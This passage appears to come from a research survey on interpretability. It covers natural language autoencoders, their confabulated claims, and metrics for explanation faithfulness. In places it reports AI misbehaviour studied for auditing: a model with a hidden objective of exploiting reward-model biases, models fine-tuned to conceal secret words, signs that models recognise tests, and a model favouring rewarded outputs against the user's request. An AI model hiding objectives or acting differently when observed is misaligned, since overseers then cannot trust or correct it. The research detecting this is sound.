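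Training therefore uses paired text before reconstruction begins. Claude wrote the summaries from the passages and never saw an activation, so they are outside information, like the answers that o1-preview wrote for LIT. Claude was also instructed to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the passage was cut. When a finished NLA describes what the explained model expects to come next, it may reflect Claude's idea of how language models think. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Claude's influence continues because later training penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from how it wrote at the end of the warm start.

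In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much of the summaries' content survives training. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote. In one run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to all its explanations, but dropped it completely within the first 100 of about 780 updates. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 updates, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor.

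False descriptions of the passage were much more persistent. In a third run, Claude had to make every statement false but related to the passage. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what share of the finished NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Summaries in the warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

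The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, so a user can't tell from the FVE which of them is more truthful. Training on reconstruction removed outside information that didn't help reconstruct the activations, but it didn't remove false statements that varied with the text.

Both NLAs in the table may have relied mostly on the same true fragment, the end of the passage, which would help explain the result. Claude nearly always quoted the end correctly, even when told to lie, and the end seems to matter most. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained using only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the passage's final word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Their experiment was also limited to one small model and a fifth of the usual data.

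### Evidence that explanations reflect the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models. Reconstruction training raised their FVE from about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8. The explanations also became more useful for answering questions with known answers, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests had no input-only baseline, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a language model with the full text would do well on all of them.

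Steering gives more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and went on to rhyme it with "rabbit". The NLA's explanations already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in an explanation, then passed the original and the edited text through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$, to the model's activation at the line break:

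$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings.

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a vector with the expected effect on the model. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a vector that promotes "mouse" might have worked even if the model had not yet planned a rhyme.

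Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another experiment where the edit didn't name the new output. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations produced a vector, and odd answers were more common with it than with a random vector. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice, but question whether it is a belief about rewards. A representation of the prompt's instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, would respond to the vector in the same way.

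Some of the best evidence comes from explanations that led researchers to a problem in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user as a native speaker of that language long before the reply began, and sometimes before any visible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

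NLAs also suggested that Claude models often represent a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing benchmark formatting, or how artificial a prompt looks, would show the same pattern. The results show that NLAs detect some difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that "the model believes this is a test" correctly describes that difference.

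### An audit with a copy of the target

The audit described earlier, in which an agent must find out why a model exploits the biases of reward models, also tested NLAs. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, they did so in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

Some of the NLA's explanations mentioned the invented Oxford study of reward-model biases, even for generic prompts. The NLA's training texts did not include the study, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the audited model, which had learned about it. The verbalizer could therefore have mentioned the study from memory.

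That may not matter much for this audit. An agent wins by showing that the target knows about the biases as a documented phenomenon, and the target also knows anything the copy remembers from before the NLA training. It matters more if the auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe. The verbalizer could recognise a recipe with chocolate and recall the study, even if the target had not used that knowledge when writing the recipe.

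There is some evidence against pure recall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs for a later layer named individual biases but didn't mention reward models. If the verbalizer had simply produced memorized details for any suspicious response, the choice of layer should have mattered less. A more direct check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary version of the model that had not been trained on text about the study. If mentions of the study depend on information in the activations, they should then disappear.

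*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* runs nearly the reverse of this check. It applies NLAs to models that others had fine-tuned to hide a secret word, so the verbalizer had not learned which model hid which word. When the NLA described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, it recovered the word for most models. So an NLA can recover some things that its target learned later, at least when fine-tuning leaves as strong a trace as a secret word seems to.

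### How many claims have no support

An NLA explanation usually makes several claims about the input text that can be checked against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into claims and judge each one. According to Zhang and Turner's account of the results, 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about other details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the explanations and put little trust in single details.

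Lek and colleagues, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model compared each explanation with the source text up to the point of the activation, and counted a claim as supported if the text stated or implied it.

| Explained model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Continuation identified |
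|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The last column shows how often a judge that had read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. So the explanations contained a lot of information about the text, even though most of their claims had no support in it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name. The explanation correctly indicated that a real name had just appeared but offered three wrong names.

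Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but it rose with the FVE when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models. Across the checkpoints of each run, the FVE correlated with their index of confabulation at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because half of the index measures writing defects, such as repetition and unfinished sentences, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The share of unsupported claims itself rose by no more than 11 percentage points.

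Most of the unsupported claims must therefore already have been present after the warm start, as in Zhang and Turner's normal run, where only 21% of claims were true at that point. A likely reason is that the model that wrote the summaries (Claude for Zhang and Turner, a Qwen model for Lek and colleagues' reruns) could read the passage and include names and quotations from it. The verbalizer had to learn to write similar summaries from one activation, which may not be enough to identify a name in the passage, so imitating the summaries teaches it to supply a name even when it can't tell which one is right.

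### Why reconstruction can reward a false claim

For vectors of length one, the squared error depends only on the angle between them:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(h,\hat h).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation comes from a passage about the Korean court that names no king. Given "a historical text", the reconstructor produces a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the original. Given "the text mentions King Jungjong", the cosine rises to 0.8, because the reconstructor has learned that the verbalizer tends to name this king when the passage is about Korean history. The reconstruction errors are 0.8 for the true description and 0.4 for the false one, so training favours the false one. "Korean court history" might have worked just as well, but the reward would not favour it over the false description.

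An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this account. They deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it the most on average, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Related false claims therefore help reconstruction. The researchers had also hoped that confabulation would decrease over time because true claims help more, but it didn't.

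Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Of 1,517 specific claims by the released NLA for Qwen, only about 2% noticeably changed the reconstruction when replaced. The 2% is a lower bound, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The deletion and replacement results are compatible if a detail mainly conveys the theme. Replacing one Korean king with another keeps the theme, while deleting the king removes part of it. Either way, training does little to reward the verbalizer for naming the right king.

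Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation. It chose the NLA's explanation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. There were 35 such cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so this may be no better than guessing. The test also assumes that the original explanation is true. If the replaced claim was already false, neither version was true.

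Šekrst and Geld conclude more generally that a text must identify an activation to rebuild it, but need not correctly describe what the activation does. They imagine an explanation stating that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. Training rewards the claim about softening bad news only if its wording brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true. In all the experiments where researchers deleted or changed claims, those claims were about the input text, so the experiments don't show how reliable claims about the model's reasoning are.

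A verbalizer and its reconstructor could in principle go further and develop private meanings for words. This happened in all five standard runs when Dingeto trained small NLAs on synthetic stories whose content was known exactly. The reconstruction depended on false wording, and most of that dependence vanished when a separately trained reconstructor was given the same explanations. Full-sized NLAs have shown little sign of such codes so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, the FVE barely fell. The false claims in released NLAs seem to convey information through their ordinary associations.

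### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's having to commit to a single vector. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that could have led to explanation $z$. The best possible guess points in the direction of $\mu(z)$, and its expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert.$$

The best expected error depends only on the average activation given the explanation, so information that leaves this average unchanged does not reduce the error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero and the best expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

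Flow-NLA, the alternative they propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation. After a fixed rescaling of the activation to $x$, the noisy copy is

$$x_t = a_t x + b_t\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise, and the explanation earns a higher reward the more it helps. The reward sums the errors over a range of noise levels:

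$$R = -\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}.$$

If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" identifies the direction as right. In the four-direction example, the word raises the expected reward by about log 2, or one bit, which is the gain from halving the number of possibilities.

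Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own reruns of the standard method. In the table, "text properties" is a judge's accuracy at identifying properties such as topic and tense from the explanation alone. "Response type" is the judge's score for predicting whether the explained model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Explained model | Method | Text properties | Response type | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
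|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The share of unsupported claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower with Flow-NLA than with the standard method, but 61% to 73% of its claims were still unsupported. Its explanations were about as useful, apart from a drop of four points in predicting Apertus's responses. The rate of unsupported claims mostly stayed near or below its level after the warm start, whereas it rose under the standard method. Flow-NLA's reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. The improvement may be because a vague but true description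 now earns some credit, which reduces the pressure to pick a specific name, but the experiments don't test this.

### Claims that the source text can't settle

A claim without support in the text may still be true of the model's state. When Opus 4.6 was about to answer in Russian, nothing in the English message indicated that the user was Russian, so a judge who saw only the text would have had to reject that claim, even though it led researchers to the faulty data. For this reason, Lek and colleagues leave predictions about future text and claims about hidden computation out of their count. But whether a claim is excluded depends on its wording. At the line break in the poem, "the next line will probably end in rabbit" would be excluded, while "the poem is about a rabbit" would count as unsupported, although both could reflect the same plan. The rates of 76% to 93% therefore don't measure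 how often claims about the model are false. Still, many of the unsupported claims are invented names and quotations, and it is hard to see what state of the model those would describe.

One remedy is to reward claims that match the source text. Zhao and colleagues train their inverter this way, though it reconstructs the text instead of describing the activation. It writes eight candidate texts for each activation, and training favours those that preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers. For Llama, four rounds of this training raised the inverter's score on questions about the text from 0.458 to 0.608. The training also made the output more repetitive, raising the share of texts in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats from 0.6% to 28.4%.

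This reward suits a method meant to recover the input, but it has a drawback for explaining the model's state, which Lek and colleagues also foresee. If the model has inferred a name that isn't in the text, an explanation that reports the name loses reward, while an accurate paraphrase of the text gains it. The explanations would contain fewer false claims but would tell a reader less beyond what the text already says.

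Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this drawback. They modified the NLA so that its verbalizer also received activations from other layers and from earlier positions in the text. After training these NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 updates, they added 50 more in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not suffer. However, the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had inserted directly into the model's activations and that were absent from the text. When the researchers used the judge's reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

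Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal things that the explained model can't report. Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with NLA descriptions of a few activations than with the text. This comparison is stricter than most because the baseline is the explained model with the full input. But the text did contain the facts, since Claude Opus 4.8 identified them much more accurately by reading it.

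Scores on all the tests rose sharply during the first 100 updates of reconstruction training, which used no summaries, although the warm start might also have taught the verbalizer to mention such things. After those updates, scores for the period of a book began to fall even though reconstruction kept improving. Another test was about whether the model had given a wrong answer because of a misleading hint. The researchers determined this by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 updates, and none of the changes to the training method helped.

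## What faithfulness metrics catch and miss

Most of the tests described so far suit only one kind of explainer. Researchers also use more general metrics to compare explanation methods and decide which to trust. Some of these metrics give an explainer a higher score for using outside information, and others can't detect that it has done so.

### Agreement with human annotations

The simplest metric compares an explanation with the evidence people would point to. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support the correct label. A passage highlighted by the explanation counts as a match if the words it shares with an annotator's passage make up more than half of all the words the two cover.

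The annotators never saw the model, so their annotations can't depend on how it works. DeYoung and colleagues accept this and treat agreement as a measure of plausibility. An explainer trained on such annotations will score well whatever model it is meant to explain. The metric also penalises accurate explanations of bad models. In the invented X-ray example, an explainer that correctly pointed to the hospital marker would score zero, while the one that copied "opacity" from the radiologist's report would get a perfect score.

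### Deleting or keeping the highlighted words

ERASER also includes two metrics that run the model again on part of the input. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, $r$ the highlighted words and $x \setminus r$ the rest of the text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency measures how much it drops when only those words are kept, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

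Suppose a model's confidence that a film review is negative starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.2 if the review contains "dull" or "tedious" (or both), and by 0.15 if it contains "sequel". A review with all three words gets 0.85.

| Highlighted words | Confidence with only these | Sufficiency | Confidence without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| sequel | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
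| dull, tedious | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| all three | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A human annotator would probably mark "dull" and "tedious". An explainer that copied them would score fairly well, because the model does use those words, but it would lose points for leaving out "sequel". If the model ignored "dull" and "tedious", comprehensiveness would be zero. The metrics check the highlight against the model, whatever its source, which often exposes outside information. On an X-ray with both opacity and a marker, the invented classifier's score stays at 0.8 when the opacity is deleted and falls to 0.1 when only the opacity is kept.

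Both metrics are weak because they run the model on fragments of text unlike anything it normally receives. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploits this by adding a detector to a classifier of film reviews. When the detector identifies a complete review, the classifier gives its usual output. When the input is only the highlighted words, the classifier gives full confidence in its prediction, and when the input is only the remaining words, it gives zero confidence. This raised the comprehensiveness of one method's highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored with the unaltered classifier.

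The trick requires control of the model, so it doesn't show that an explainer using outside information could pass these tests on an ordinary model. But an ordinary model may also lose confidence just because the text left after a deletion looks odd, and the metrics would count that drop as evidence that the deleted words mattered.

Sufficiency is unreliable for a different reason when the explainer and the model train together. The single-pixel selector that Jethani and colleagues tested would score as almost perfectly sufficient when measured with its own predictor, because that predictor had learned what each pixel position stood for.

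### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps for image classifiers depend on the classifier at all. They replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

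Maps based on plain gradients (how much a small change to each pixel would change the output) and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomized, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

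Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients multiplies a kind of average gradient by the input. After the top layers were randomized, the correlation between its original and new maps fell to about zero, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. Someone looking only at the new map could easily have thought it still explained the prediction.

An explainer that copies the true label or a radiologist's report fails the weight-randomization test, because its text doesn't change with the weights. But an explainer that makes up reasons for the predicted label can pass. Random weights usually change the prediction, so the explainer writes different reasons, even though it has no other information about the model. Swapping in a model that gives the same answer for different reasons would expose this explainer, because its explanation would stay the same.

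*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. Results also depend on which random network is used. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders for random networks had scores closer to those for a trained network when the random weights matched the trained ones in scale than when they were the model's actual starting weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the model. Randomizing one block can help show whether a finding depends on that block or was already present in the word vectors.

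### Degenerate explanations in graph networks

Some models seem to avoid these problems by design. A graph network classifies structures made of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining version, an extractor $e$ selects a small part of the graph $G$, $R = e(G)$, as the explanation, and a classifier $g$ then predicts the label from $R$.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explanation can still be worthless. In one of the paper's datasets, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which of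 those two colours stands for which label. The network is then always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way if every graph contains a suitable node for each class.

This is the same kind of code that selectors can learn for pixels. To test whether existing metrics would detect it, the researchers trained three designs to produce such explanations on four datasets. They measured how many explanations each metric rejected, using at most 50 altered graphs per explanation. The ranges below cover the three designs.

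| Dataset | Remove everything else | Swap in the rest of another graph | New metric (EST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Film-review sentences | 8–51% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

All these explanations were bad, so a perfect metric would have rejected 100%. The new one, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph, and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

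$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Take a graph with five red and three blue nodes, for which the network selects the green node. If a metric removes everything except the green node, there are no red or blue nodes left to count. Blue is still not ahead, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes. EST also tries removing only some nodes. Without three of the red ones, blue leads by three to two and the prediction flips, although the green node is still there.

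Such explanations also arose without deliberate manipulation when Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks normally, with settings that favour small explanations. One design classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another classified 95% correctly and highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. The problem therefore depends on the design and the dataset, and accuracy doesn't show whether it is present.

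EST can wrongly reject a good explanation if a partial graph changes the prediction only because it is so unusual. It also can't detect padding. One network returned whole sentences as its explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

The leaked information in these examples is the network's own prediction, but developers can also add outside information. In another experiment, networks learned to output explanations close to the ones people had defined as correct, while relying on attributes that the explanations left out.

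### Why the criteria disagree

In the film-review example, sufficiency ranks "dull" above "sequel", while comprehensiveness ranks them the other way round. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common metrics. The third is infidelity, which applies to explanations that give every feature a number $\phi_i$. It changes the input by random amounts $I$ and compares the change in output that the numbers predict with the actual change:

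$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [m(x) - m(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria and sort them into three groups. Some test whether the explanation's scores predict changes in the output, some whether disturbing the highlighted features changes it, and some whether those features are enough to preserve it. They argue that the criteria disagree because a highlight has no definite meaning. It could mean that the model needed these words or that these words were enough, and we can only tell which from how the explanation is used.

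The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

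Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving only one doesn't remove the penalty, so both factors score zero.

Shanklin and colleagues are right that a metric needs a definite claim to test. But their approach lets a developer choose the criterion after seeing the results and pick the one on which an explainer does best. All eight criteria also compare outputs for different inputs, so they can't distinguish two models that always give the same outputs but compute them differently.

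### Predicting answers to related questions

Deletion metrics don't work for prose explanations, which may not highlight any part of the input. Hong and Roth instead tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The observer already knows the model's original answer, so this test, unlike Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability, needs no correction for explanations that give that answer away.

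*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes/no question about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They did this with and without the explanation. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

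$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over all models, NSG ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5–15% of cases, all five were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

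To find out how much of the gain required self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

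The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, even though the models that wrote them knew nothing about how the explained model worked. Those models could presumably give reasons that most capable models would act on, such as chest pain in a heart patient. An explainer with good general knowledge can therefore achieve most of the gain. The paper attributes the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points to the models' privileged knowledge of themselves. That is possible, but a high NSG alone is weak evidence of such knowledge.

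Taking the second case from real data keeps it realistic but limits what the test can detect. If two features always change together, as in the copied-feature example, an explanation that names the wrong one will still help the predictors.

### Testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, who had also led the work on activation oracles, later developed a test that edits the input instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, call it CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It finds unexpected behaviour in mostly real conversations and works out by experiment what causes it:

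1. The explained model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags anything unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new answers for each edit. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

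In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made it in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

The experiments provide claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard claims in between. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of a change is at most about 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be noise. The false claims are not obviously false, since the agent had thought each edit worth trying.

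Karvonen and colleagues then had a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, judge how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also call a tool up to five times to read the explained model's activations. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
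|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second explained model, Qwen3-8B, either. Neither more tool calls nor a night of automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5 made a difference.

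The baseline works like the input-only baseline for verbalizers, but it also includes the model's answer. Without this baseline, the tools' AUC of 0.81 would have looked impressive.

Access to the natural language autoencoder (NLA) changed 16% of Opus's predictions on true claims and 10% on false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

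The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never said that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already get from the conversation.

In one failure, a plausible description misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

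These results seem to conflict with the audits in which the same kinds of tools succeeded. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to hide something leaves unusual content in its activations, such as a secret word that is not in the prompt. An auditor can spot the word without knowing what it causes. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually some feature of the prompt. The predictor already has that feature in its input but lacks the information linking it to the behaviour.

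They also examined four discoveries from the original NLA research, including the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian and the planned rhyme with "rabbit". They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had pointed to. This makes the discoveries weaker evidence that reading activations was necessary, though it doesn't mean that the NLA's explanations were guesses.

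CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. It excluded methods that change them, such as steering and activation patching, because using them would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The test also covers only claims about behaviour, so an NLA could describe an activation correctly and still not help if the description doesn't indicate what would happen after an edit. The result is good evidence that these tools don't yet explain this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show that their descriptions are false.

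Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to look for privileged self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for self-explanations, but it tested explanations by larger models that had not been trained for the task, on simple yes/no questions. CHIVE tested predictions by small, fine-tuned models on a much wider range of behaviour. Training may also have given both small models enough evidence about the behaviour they were predicting to hide any advantage from self-knowledge.

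### Which outside information the metrics can expose

Suppose a model produced an output for one reason, and an explainer with outside information gave a different one. The table shows whether each metric would detect the error. Most entries are inferred from how the metrics work, because few experiments have tested them this way.

| Metric | True label | Annotations, captions or reports | Correlations in a dataset | Explainer's own knowledge |
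|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotations | No | No | No | No |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Usually, unless explainer and model trained together | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Model randomization | Yes | Yes | No, if the attributions also depend on the model | No, if the explainer sees the prediction |
| EST (self-explaining networks only) | Usually, even if they trained together | Usually | Usually | Usually |
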